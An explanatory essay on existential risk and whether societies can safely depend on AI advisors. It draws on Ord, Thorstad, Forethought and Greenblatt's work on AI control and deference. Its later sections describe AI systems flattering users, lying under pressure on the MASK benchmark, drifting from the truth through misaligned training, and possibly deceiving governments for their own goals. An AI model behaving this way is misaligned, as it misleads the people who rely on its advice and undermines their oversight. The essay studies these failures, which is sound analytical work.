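# Existential risk and the trustworthiness of AI advisors

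## Background: the time of perils and the hope placed in AI advice

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risk* (2013). Besides extinction, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) includes a worldwide collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a failed form of society that nobody can escape, which could arise without killing anyone.

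Some researchers hope that artificial intelligence can help humanity through these dangers by supplying better forecasts and advice than people have now. But a civilisation that survives because it took good advice may have to keep getting good advice, and its safety would then depend on whether its advisors are honest and whom they really serve.

### Power and wisdom

The worry about the present period in particular owes much to the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering science, gaining the means to destroy themselves, and then either setting limits in time or perishing. He called this period the time of perils. He thought humanity's trouble came less from science itself than from our having "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise".

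Ord adopts this diagnosis. He argues that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover, and that the gap between its power and its wisdom is growing. Advice could help most directly with foresight. Societies mostly learn about danger by trial and error. When a bridge falls down, for example, engineers change how they build them. There is no second attempt after an existential catastrophe, so people have to anticipate it.

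In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the main parts of that estimate: less than one in 2,000 per century for all natural causes together, about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in ten for AI. AI therefore accounts for more than half of the estimated total, so people who hope AI will rescue us are relying on what Ord considers the largest single source of the danger.

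Nobody can check such figures against past cases. The reviewer remarks that a more sceptical treatment of thin evidence might give one in 1,000 instead of one in six. Ord's 2024 update, *The Precipice Revisited*, gives no new total. His estimates were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had changed much, though nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen. His one in six assumes that humanity will recognise the danger and respond to it. Under business as usual, he thinks the risk would be about twice as high.

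The *time of perils hypothesis* holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. If the risk instead stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have only about a 16 per cent chance of surviving another thousand years.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad, the main critic of the time of perils hypothesis, questions why existential risk should fall. He argues that if new technology has made the present dangerous, more powerful technology should make the future more dangerous, unless people become far better at managing it. Sagan and Ord reply that humanity may grow wiser, but Thorstad objects that neither explains much about what growing wiser would involve or how it would cut the risk so steeply. He grants that prejudice may recede and that governments may learn to plan further ahead, but he regards these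 as moderate and familiar trends. He thinks even political unity would do too little. Some countries already contain a twentieth of the world's people, so a world government would have at most about twenty times as many people to protect as they do, and he thinks the hypothesis needs an improvement orders of magnitude larger.

AI advice is one candidate for the missing detail. It might let impatient and quarrelsome people act roughly as wiser people would on the questions that matter most, even if their character did not improve.

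### Unforced errors

How far better judgment would help depends on how catastrophes come about. Against someone who wants to destroy the world, good forecasts are of limited use. Against a government about to blunder they might be worth a great deal. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), argues that blunders make up most of the risk. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. "Epistemics" is shorthand for the ways in which people and institutions arrive at their beliefs.)

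Finnveden argues that the vast majority of powerful people do not want humanity to die out, and he strongly suspects that they could stop the few who do from bringing it about. He thinks the vast majority also do not want an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the world from human beings, but that many of them underestimate the chance of one. He concludes that if either disaster happens, the most likely reason is that people who could have prevented it, and would have wanted to, misjudged the danger. He calls this an unforced error, a tennis term for a point that a player loses through their own mistake rather than the opponent's skill.

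If he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve. (Beliefs are well calibrated when, for instance, about a fifth of the things a person calls 20 per cent likely do happen.) He therefore attributes more than half of the takeover risk to mistaken beliefs. This figure is one researcher's judgment, with no model or data behind it, and for extinction he says only "most".

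Ord recounts an episode that shows the kind of error Finnveden has in mind. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American warship dropped warning charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been out of radio contact for days, and its crew did not know whether war had begun. Captain Valentin Savitsky supposed that it might have and ordered the torpedo made ready. The political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, agreed. On the three other submarines in the group, that would have been enough to fire, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59. His consent was also required, and he refused. Savitsky had acted on a wrong guess about whether war had begun. The case also shows a limit of advice, since even a very good advisor ashore could not have reached him.

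A more general doubt about Finnveden's argument is that people may see a danger clearly and go ahead anyway. Two states racing to build powerful AI might each accept a serious chance of takeover because each thinks that losing to the other would be nearly as bad. Finnveden names such races as another significant reason for his worry. He expects them mainly between states, because a government that saw a significant chance of takeover would stop the race among its own companies. He is fairly optimistic that even an international race would end if everyone involved put the probability of takeover at 20 per cent or more. That may be right, but besides having accurate beliefs about the risk, each government would have to be confident that its rival saw the same danger and would also stop.

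A second gap between good advice and good decisions is that people may not believe the advice. Finnveden estimates what would happen if people held well-calibrated beliefs, but an advisor can only offer such beliefs. He notes that political and self-serving incentives distort what people believe today, and he sees no reason why these incentives would disappear when better evidence arrives. People often accept the truth when someone explains it clearly enough, but a society that reasons badly may be unable to tell which methods lead to the truth, and so continue to reason badly.

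### What an AI advisor would do

An AI advisor is an AI system whose forecasts, analysis or recommendations people use to make decisions, regardless of who formally makes them. For example, a chatbot is an AI advisor when a finance minister asks it how likely a banking crisis is, and so is software that ranks options for an army staff before a general sees them.

Most people seeking advice from AI today would use a language model, a program that learns to predict what comes next in text and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An AI system is aligned when it tries to do what the people it works for want, and misaligned when it pursues something else. A system can have extensive knowledge without being aligned. Ord points out that language models have absorbed vast quantities of human writing, including many judgments about right and wrong, so the difficulty now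 is making them care about ethics rather than giving them enough information about it.

Finnveden looks to AI for this, rather than to more and better human experts, partly because anyone can copy software for almost nothing. Researchers can also control what an AI system has and has not seen, so they can run the same question again under different ways of reasoning and find out which works best. He guesses that forecasting as a discipline has never caught on widely among human professionals because professions change their customs slowly, and because putting probabilities on events and keeping score helps, but not enough for an outsider to beat people with experience in a field. AI developers already measure their systems in numbers, so they have less of a culture to overcome.

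In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose work on several kinds of AI tools that could reduce existential risk. They want forecasting systems that can predict new technologies and their strategic effects. If rival parties trusted the same system, its forecasts could also help them form similar expectations. They want AI that checks facts and assesses how truthful other AI systems are. They also want AI to help with philosophy, because they think humanity could make a catastrophic moral error that is hard to notice.

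Because accurate beliefs alone do not end a race, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add tools for coordination, such as software that negotiates on behalf of many parties or verifies that a treaty's signatories are complying. A last group of tools addresses particular dangers directly, for example by automating AI safety research or screening for attempts to make a pandemic virus. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help a small group take and hold power, and that tools for making binding commitments could bind humanity to choices made before it is wise enough to choose well.

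Much of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's case is about timing. Markets will eventually produce many of these applications, and they do not expect anyone to bring a key one forward by decades. But when AI is advancing quickly, a few months may determine whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it is meant to meet. A group can generally speed up a useful tool alone, whereas slowing down a harmful one more often requires wide agreement. They suggest that perhaps 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk should already focus on this work, and that the share could reasonably pass half by the time the tools become important.

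Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) later made more concrete proposals. "Ambient superforecasting" would let anyone type in a question about the future, as they would into a search engine, and get an estimate as good as that of a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of prediction. "Automated deep briefings" would gather the relevant facts for any decision a person faced. "Guardian angels" would run in the background and warn users in real time when they were about to do something they might regret. These proposals differ in how much they leave to the user, who would have to frame a question to get a forecast but would rely on a guardian angel to alert them that there was a question to consider.

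Ben Goldhaber makes the boldest version of the claim in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, where he predicts that listening to AI advisors could avert the apocalypse. He is mainly concerned with an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that begins once AI systems can design better AI systems. His argument assumes that people everywhere turn to AI advisors they trust, and that the advisors deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true. It also assumes that the advisors share enough of these methods for people and advisors to rely on one another's reasoning. Under these conditions, if an intelligence explosion is dangerous, the advisors will tell their users to avoid it. Everyone will know that everyone else is hearing the same thing, so governments and publics can act together.

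This would help with the problem of the race, because rivals in a race lack confidence about what the other side believes. But the argument assumes that the advisors deserve trust, and Goldhaber gives several reasons they might not. They might flatter their users or pick up a bias from developers with a commercial interest in playing down catastrophic risk, and people might have no way to check that the advice is sound. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, also from Forethought, raises the same difficulty. Forethought expects that building useful systems will eventually be the easy part, and that making sure people trust the right ones will be hard.

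Thorstad criticises the time of perils hypothesis but leaves open whether AI could end the period. In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that it might, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, because it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper. AI advice is milder than rule by a single entity, since people would still make the decisions, at least formally. It is also more specific than the general growth in wisdom that Thorstad examines and finds insufficient.

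Ord calls the condition that should follow the perils existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He expects norms, treaties and institutions to keep it low, and he expects establishing them to take decades. A society that survived the perils because of AI advice might build such institutions too, but it would probably design and run them with the same advisors' help, so its safety could still depend on AI advice after the perils had ended.

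## From taking advice to depending on it: the argument that risk moves to the advisor

People can take advice without relying on it. Someone who weighs an advisor's reasons against what she already knows can still disagree, and can often say why. She defers when she acts on the advisor's judgment without being able to confirm it independently. Dependence goes further and describes a whole society that can no longer decide well without the advisor and cannot easily stop using it.

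Even people who take an umbrella because of a weather forecast are deferring to the forecaster, since almost none of them could have produced the forecast. But they know by evening whether it rained, and after a few months they know roughly how far to trust the forecaster. A driver who follows satellite navigation through an unfamiliar city defers at every junction. If she has thrown away her maps and never learned the roads, she also depends on it in a small way, though a failure will probably delay her by no more than an hour.

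A wrong prescription can kill, and the patient seldom knows enough to check the dose. He relies on other people, such as a pharmacist or a second doctor, to catch a mistake, so he depends on the medical system but hardly at all on the doctor who wrote the prescription.

Suppose an AI system advising a head of government predicts that a rival state's laboratory will release an engineered virus within two years unless she intervenes, and no human can reproduce the forecast. If she intervenes and no virus appears, nobody will know whether one would have appeared otherwise. She can get a second opinion only if another system of similar ability exists. Following one such forecast is deference, but it becomes dependence if she starts facing decisions like this every week, her officials can no longer make them unaided, and giving up the system would leave her country worse off than its rivals.

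### Authority and the right to withdraw it

Deferring to experts can be reasonable. The philosopher John Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He argues that a layman can reasonably believe such things because he can have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for believing them. Hardwig thinks that if he tried to be self-sufficient in everything, his beliefs would be uninformed. Elizabeth Fricker, quoted in *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy*, thinks that anyone who attempted this would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* offers an ideal of thinking for oneself that does not require intellectual independence.

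A head of government who ignored every forecast she could not reproduce would probably govern worse. But Hardwig's defence of the layman who trusts an expert works only if the layman has good grounds for believing that the expert knows the subject and is reporting honestly. For a human expert, those grounds include training, colleagues and a reputation to lose. People would need other grounds for trusting an AI advisor.

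In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski gives a stronger account of deference. She argues that if I have reason to think I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working the matter out myself, the authority's belief should replace my own reasons rather than be added to them. For example, a patient who accepts his doctor as an authority on doses should not average the doctor's figure with his own guess.

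Putting aside our own reasons to defer to an authority is sensible while the authority is good, but dangerous if it goes wrong, because those reasons might have warned us. The essay *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests giving the people we defer to "stewardship, not authority". Stewards have real control over our judgments, but we keep a record of how they use it and can take it back. We can also decide beforehand what would make us stop deferring, such as visible errors in an expert's stated case or a history of plausible arguments that turned out to be false.

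A dependent society may keep the legal right to dismiss its advisor, but using that right would do the society more harm than it could withstand.

### Partial and full deference

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, describes the steps between no trust and complete trust. Besides giving advice, the AI systems he discusses would do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, deal with other threats and make strategic decisions.

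At one extreme, known as AI control, people rely only on safeguards that would hold even if the AI system were plotting against them. Under partial deference, they keep some weaker safeguards and trust the system in certain areas where its work is hard to check, while humans keep doing the work in others. They can also defer task by task, as when a government accepts an AI system's economic forecasts but refuses to let it decide whether to build a more powerful successor. Under full deference, people trust the system with everything and have no effective safeguards left, so they would be in trouble if it turned out to be seriously misaligned. Greenblatt stresses that both the trust and the loss of control come in degrees.

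Greenblatt thinks that avoiding deference to AI systems will become steadily less competitive. If humanity is short of time, he thinks the best available strategy is probably to defer fully to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires. He calls the risks of doing this in a hurry huge, and would much prefer more time. He hopes that a good enough first generation would improve its own alignment and judgment and pass both on to its successors. He personally estimates that, given a good start, such systems would have perhaps a more than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month over rivals and other dangers, but this estimate depends heavily on the good start. For most of his discussion, he assumes that the systems are not secretly working against their users.

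### The argument in five steps

The objection to relying on AI advice for survival can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Societies will come to depend on AI advice for decisions that bear on their survival.
2. Whoever supplies this advice largely determines the decisions.
3. The advice can fail because the advisor is dishonest or misaligned, or because someone has captured it. (Capture is control or influence that makes an advisor serve someone other than the people it advises, without their knowledge.)
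4. Some of these failures are ones that the users could neither reliably detect nor survive.
5. So the society's safety depends on the advisor.

If the premises are true, the risk moves to the advisor, and catastrophe depends on its failure instead of on the dangers it was meant to prevent. The third premise claims only that such failures are possible. The premises about dependence and the supplier's influence are predictions about how governments and people will behave, and there is already some evidence about both.

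### Will societies come to depend on AI advice?

The main reason to expect dependence is competition. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Once AI makes better and faster decisions about investment or suppliers, a company that insists on close human oversight falls behind companies that do not. Decision-makers in government face similar pressure, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who give in to it to eventually replace those who resist.

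They also describe how deference could turn into dependence. When people expect machines to take over a task, fewer young people train for it and employers stop paying for the training. Human performance then declines, which strengthens the case for using the machine. The expectation alone can start this process, even before the machine is any good at the task.

The argument is most convincing for companies, since a badly run company can go bankrupt within a year. Governments are under less pressure, because a state can decide slowly for decades and still exist, and its voters may prefer that. Competition is fiercest between states that fear each other, and many decisions about survival arise between such states. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks from AI, read one another's reasons anonymously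 and then revised their ratings. Competition between AI developers or states tied for the highest expected severity over the next five years. The experts gave it on average a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, if nobody took further precautions. But these are opinions, and the experts were rating a race to develop and use AI quickly, which is broader than reliance on its advice.

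The United Arab Emirates has gone unusually far in bringing AI advice into government. In June 2025, the prime minister announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. The system would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies and analyse decisions as members made them.

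In September 2026 the cabinet approved a more elaborate system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisors that analyse proposed policies and laws, estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare them with practice abroad and make recommendations. They are to work with ministers around the clock and follow up on whether their decisions are carried out. The AI advisor will also support a separate system, approved at the same meeting, for issuing cabinet decisions quickly and without interruption.

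Later that month the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, chaired the first meeting of its executive council to use an AI platform. AI tools shaped the discussion of major public programmes, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). In November the UAE unveiled a federal platform called FedAI, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). The country's leaders describe these efforts partly as a contest. In May, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the prime minister said he wanted the UAE to be the world's leading government in adopting agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step.

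These announcements come from a government proud of its programme, and they include nothing about how often ministers follow the recommendations or what happens when they refuse. The cabinet's business is also mostly ordinary. At its September meeting, besides approving its AI advisor, it dealt with ecotourism, driverless cars and school lessons, and authorised the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda. No minister could study all of that personally, so ministers must already have been deferring to their officials. The UAE is therefore good evidence that a modern cabinet will take AI advice, and it gives some reason to expect deference, because an overloaded minister has little time to check the advice. It is not yet evidence that cabinets depend on AI, least of all in decisions about survival.

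### Does the supplier of advice determine the decision?

A person who defers completely lets the advisor decide. Evidence is needed about everyone else who listens to an AI system but believes they are making up their own mind.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how far such people's opinions would move. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a position on British public policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either an AI model or a human, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

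The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose their topics, did research beforehand, practised, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinion by about 14 points on average compared with the control group. It beat the debaters by 6 points, and by about 4 after they had trained with a tool for practising against the AI. In the third experiment, it beat the canvassers by 5.9 points.

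Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the number of claims the AI made. It made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation. When they limited it to the speed and message length of a human debater, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). A minister reading a long AI briefing in a hurry is in a similar position to these participants.

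In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared. This fading matters less for an advisor than for an election campaign, because a minister may sign an order the same afternoon they get the advice and can consult the advisor again the next day.

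A shift of 14 points might change which side a person near the middle of the scale takes, but it would leave a convinced opponent opposed. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about questions they would not have to settle, whereas a minister has staff, rivals and a party to answer to. The researchers had also instructed the AI models to persuade, which an honest advisor's developers would presumably not do.

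The same experiments suggest that the influence would end up with the companies that build the AI. Even if both sides in a dispute have equally good AI, Hackenburg and colleagues point out, these companies have an advantage because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. An official who approves the sources for a cabinet's AI advisor has similar influence. The UAE's system bases its recommendations on approved inputs and sources, so whoever chooses them can affect many recommendations without arguing for any of them.

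One objection is that people can refuse advice. If an advisor forecasts that a treaty has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing, people can still decide whether the treaty is worth the risk. Greenblatt also wants humans to keep making the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

But on questions of fact, refusing advice helps only someone who can tell when the advice is wrong. Suppose a minister facing yes-or-no questions gets 70 in 100 right on her own, her AI advisor gets 95 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 32 questions in every 100, and the advisor will be right on 28 or 29 of those. If the minister overrules it whenever they disagree, she will again get only 70 right. Unless she can recognise the three or four disagreements in which it is wrong, she does best never to overrule it. She can still refuse its advice but has good reason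 not to, so she will also follow it if it deceives her.

The claim that the supplier "largely determines" decisions is therefore too strong as a general description of people who take advice. It is nearly true of officials who defer, and sensible officials will defer more as the advisor improves. A weaker claim would also support the argument, since the supplier's honesty would matter enormously if bad advice could change even a few of the decisions on which survival depends.

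### One decisive failure or many small ones

An advisor could fail all at once, for example by telling a government that an unsafe new AI system is safe to release, and the government might have no chance to correct the mistake. Ord thinks of existential catastrophe as a single decisive event like this, and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, treats his view as typical of the field. She contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

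Suppose an AI advisor recommends trimming the budget for disease surveillance a little each year. Each cut is defensible, and the loss from any one is too small to notice. When a dangerous virus appears, the government detects it two months late. No single recommendation caused the disaster, and an investigator who examined them one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

The harm from ordinary mistakes does not usually accumulate, because some mistakes cancel out and people repair much of the damage as they go. It accumulates only if the errors tend in the same direction or the society is losing its ability to make repairs. Relying on one advisor makes errors more likely to tend in the same direction, because a bias in the system affects every ministry that uses it.

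The argument's premise about dependence concerns decisions that bear on survival, and cabinets make hardly any of those. If harm can accumulate, the premise also has to cover routine advice about budgets and regulations, because that advice could matter too. The UAE's ministers have begun to receive this kind of advice from AI.

The premise about how advice fails also looks incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. States and economies have served people partly because they needed human work and thought, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Even if every ministry had an honest advisor that did what the ministry wanted, the public could end up with no say. Safety would then depend on institutions as well as on the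 advisor.

### Less risk and more concentrated risk

The argument concludes that safety depends on the advisor, not that the advisor makes people less safe. Risk reduction is a fall in the total probability of catastrophe, and risk concentration is the share of the remaining probability that comes from a single source of failure.

Good advice can reduce a society's total risk while concentrating the remaining risk in the advisor. If advice cut the risk from 16 per cent to 4 per cent, and 3 of the remaining 4 points came from possible failures of the advisor, the society would be four times safer, but three-quarters of its remaining risk would come from one source. That share would rise if the other dangers kept shrinking, even if the advisor became no more likely to fail. If advisor failure contributed 15 points instead of 3, and everything else contributed 1, the total risk would still be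 16 per cent, and nearly all of it would come from the advisor.

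## Honesty and alignment: how an AI advisor can mislead

How much an advisor adds to the remaining risk depends on the ways it can fail and whether anyone would notice in time. Suppose a government plans a laboratory to study dangerous viruses and asks its AI advisor whether the design is safe. The ventilation has a fault that could let a virus escape, but the advisor says the design is safe.

An AI advisor that misleads a minister may have made an honest mistake. It may be flattering the minister, or stating something it does not believe. Training may have given it an inaccurate way of judging safety without its developers noticing. Or it may be deceiving the government to pursue its own goals. The minister reads the same advice in all five cases, and a check that exposes one of these failures can miss another.

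### Mistakes and flattery

An honest mistake might come from incomplete data. If the system learned about laboratory accidents from published reports, and laboratories publish few of their accidents, it will underestimate how often ventilation fails. Training makes this worse when it rewards guessing confidently more than admitting ignorance. The minister has a fair chance of discovering the mistake because the system is not hiding anything. An engineer who asks for its reasons will see which reports it relied on and can point out what they omit.

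Even the strongest models make mistakes of judgment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. In a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered, and a safety review depends heavily on that judgment.

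The advisor might instead call the laboratory safe because the minister wants to hear that. She has already announced the project, and the wording of her question shows how proud she is of it. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with its users and praise their ideas. It can arise when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, because people like answers that agree with them.

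In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. The formal tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy.

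Users may not object to flattery even when it harms them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared how 11 AI models and people responded to users who described something they had done. The models approved of the users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when a user mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who interacted with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. These experiments concerned personal conflicts rather than policy questions such as ventilation systems, but ministers have the same reasons as anyone else to enjoy agreement.

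A ministry that suspects flattery can easily test for it. Its staff can ask the question again, first in the words of someone who opposes the laboratory and then in words that reveal no preference. If the answer changes with the asker's apparent view, the advisor is tailoring its answer to the asker. Anthropic runs a related test, which measures how often a model rejects a false assumption in a question. A minister's question about how to publicise her laboratory's excellent ventilation would contain such an assumption if the ventilation were poor. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's results from April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 56.7 per cent.

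### Statements the system does not believe

Suppose a government instructs its AI advisor to defend official policy in everything it writes. A minister asks the advisor whether her laboratory is safe, and it answers yes. But the laboratory's type of ventilation has a fault, which a copy of the same model without the instruction describes when an engineer asks about it. Developers train models both to follow instructions and to be honest, and here the advisor followed its instruction instead of being honest.

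*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of dishonesty. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so the paper uses a working definition in which a model believes whatever it answers consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie.

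Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The researchers first give the model a situation that creates pressure to misstate the fact, such as a request to draft a misleading press statement. They then ask neutrally about the same fact three times to find out what the model believes, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions to check whether the belief is stable. Another AI model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares them. The model has lied if its claim under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. An advisor that wrongly believed the laboratory was safe, and said so, would therefore be honest but inaccurate.

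*The MASK Benchmark*, by Ren and colleagues, lists results for ten prominent models. Grok 2 lied most often, in 63 per cent of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 per cent. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), but honesty fell (a correlation of −0.60). According to the paper's summary, an explicit instruction to always be honest improved honesty by about 12 per cent, and a change to the model's internal activity improved it by about 14 per cent in some cases, though neither eliminated lying.

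Later results are better, at least for some developers. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, gives honesty scores from about 42 to 96 per cent. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced its lying, and Mythos Preview reached 95.4 per cent in Anthropic's tests. But progress has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to say something it knew to be false when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tested seven newer models. Two were much more honest than their computing power would predict, but most of the others followed the old pattern.

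A model with an honesty score of 95 per cent may have plainly stated what it believed only 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The score counts every answer that is not a lie, including evasions and cases in which the model has no stable belief, and Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25 to 35 per cent of answers. The benchmark also doesn't measure omissions, so an advisor that described the laboratory's excellent filters at length and never mentioned the ventilation fault would pass.

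In 2025 xAI required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark before release. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. That is a little harsh, because a model that will lie when told to is a poor choice of advisor. But in most of the test's scenarios, someone else gives the model a reason to lie, so the results reveal little about what it would do for its own reasons.

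### Why advice is harder to train than code

Developers can train a model to write code by running its programs and rewarding the model when a program works. They can repeat this as many times as they can afford. Forethought cites this ready access to the right answer, or ground truth, as one reason AI systems have become so good at programming.

Short-range forecasts also have a ground truth. A common way to grade them is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. If the true chance is 80 per cent, no other answer has a better average score, so training on Brier scores rewards a system for reporting what it believes. Forethought also suggests training models only on text written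 before a certain date. Developers could then test their forecasting methods on later events whose outcomes they know but the models do not.

The laboratory is a harder case because, if the yearly chance of a virus escaping is small, nobody may be able to grade the forecast for generations. And whether the laboratory is *safe* depends partly on how much risk is worth taking for a new vaccine, which no future event will settle. Forethought finds the same difficulty in conceptual research, where it is hard to tell whether an explanation clarifies something or is merely satisfying. People are poor judges of this at the time, so training that rewards answers people find helpful could easily produce persuasive answers instead of true ones. Finnveden writes in his essay for Forethought that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something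 true. It is likewise easier to measure whether a technology works than whether someone correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe.

Suppose the developers trained the advisor on safety reviews graded by experienced officials, who gave high marks to calm, thorough reviews that cited many written procedures. The advisor learned to write such reviews, and in doing so learned to give procedures more weight than the risk that a tired technician will ignore them. When it reviews the new laboratory, it finds excellent procedures and concludes that the design is safe.

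Forethought calls this epistemic misalignment, a tool's undetected tendency to steer its users' beliefs towards something other than the truth. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people start optimising for it. The advisor may have no hidden belief that the laboratory is dangerous. In that case it would give the same answer to neutral questions, and MASK would rate it as honest. An engineer can correct an isolated mistake about ventilation, which affects only one review, but a mistaken way of weighing evidence affects every review. It may also go unnoticed, because the officials best placed to catch it are the ones whose preferences produced it.

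Some possible consequences are much larger than a laboratory accident. Forethought gives the example of a civilisation that hands the universe over to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, or that mistreats conscious ones.

Developers can slow this drift by having people grade the answers more carefully, but human grading becomes relatively more expensive as AI takes over more of the research. AI systems could do the grading instead, but Forethought points out that this starts a regress. If an AI judge trains the advisor, something has to ensure that the judge is sound, and if that is another AI judge, it has to be checked too. The result depends on whether subtle errors in the early systems shrink or grow as each generation trains the next.

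Small differences between generations compound quickly. If each generation kept 80 per cent of the bias of the one before, about a tenth would remain after ten generations. If each enlarged the bias by 20 per cent, the tenth would have about six times the original bias. Real biases will not change at such a steady rate. For judgments without a ground truth, nobody knows whether the bias is shrinking or growing, because measuring it would require the missing answers.

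In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt hopes that a good first generation of AI systems would improve its successors, but this depends on errors shrinking from one generation to the next. He is fairly confident that such a starting point exists but thinks it may be very hard to reach. He also warns that even well-meaning systems might not know how much work their own alignment still needed, since they would have the same trouble evaluating it that humans do.

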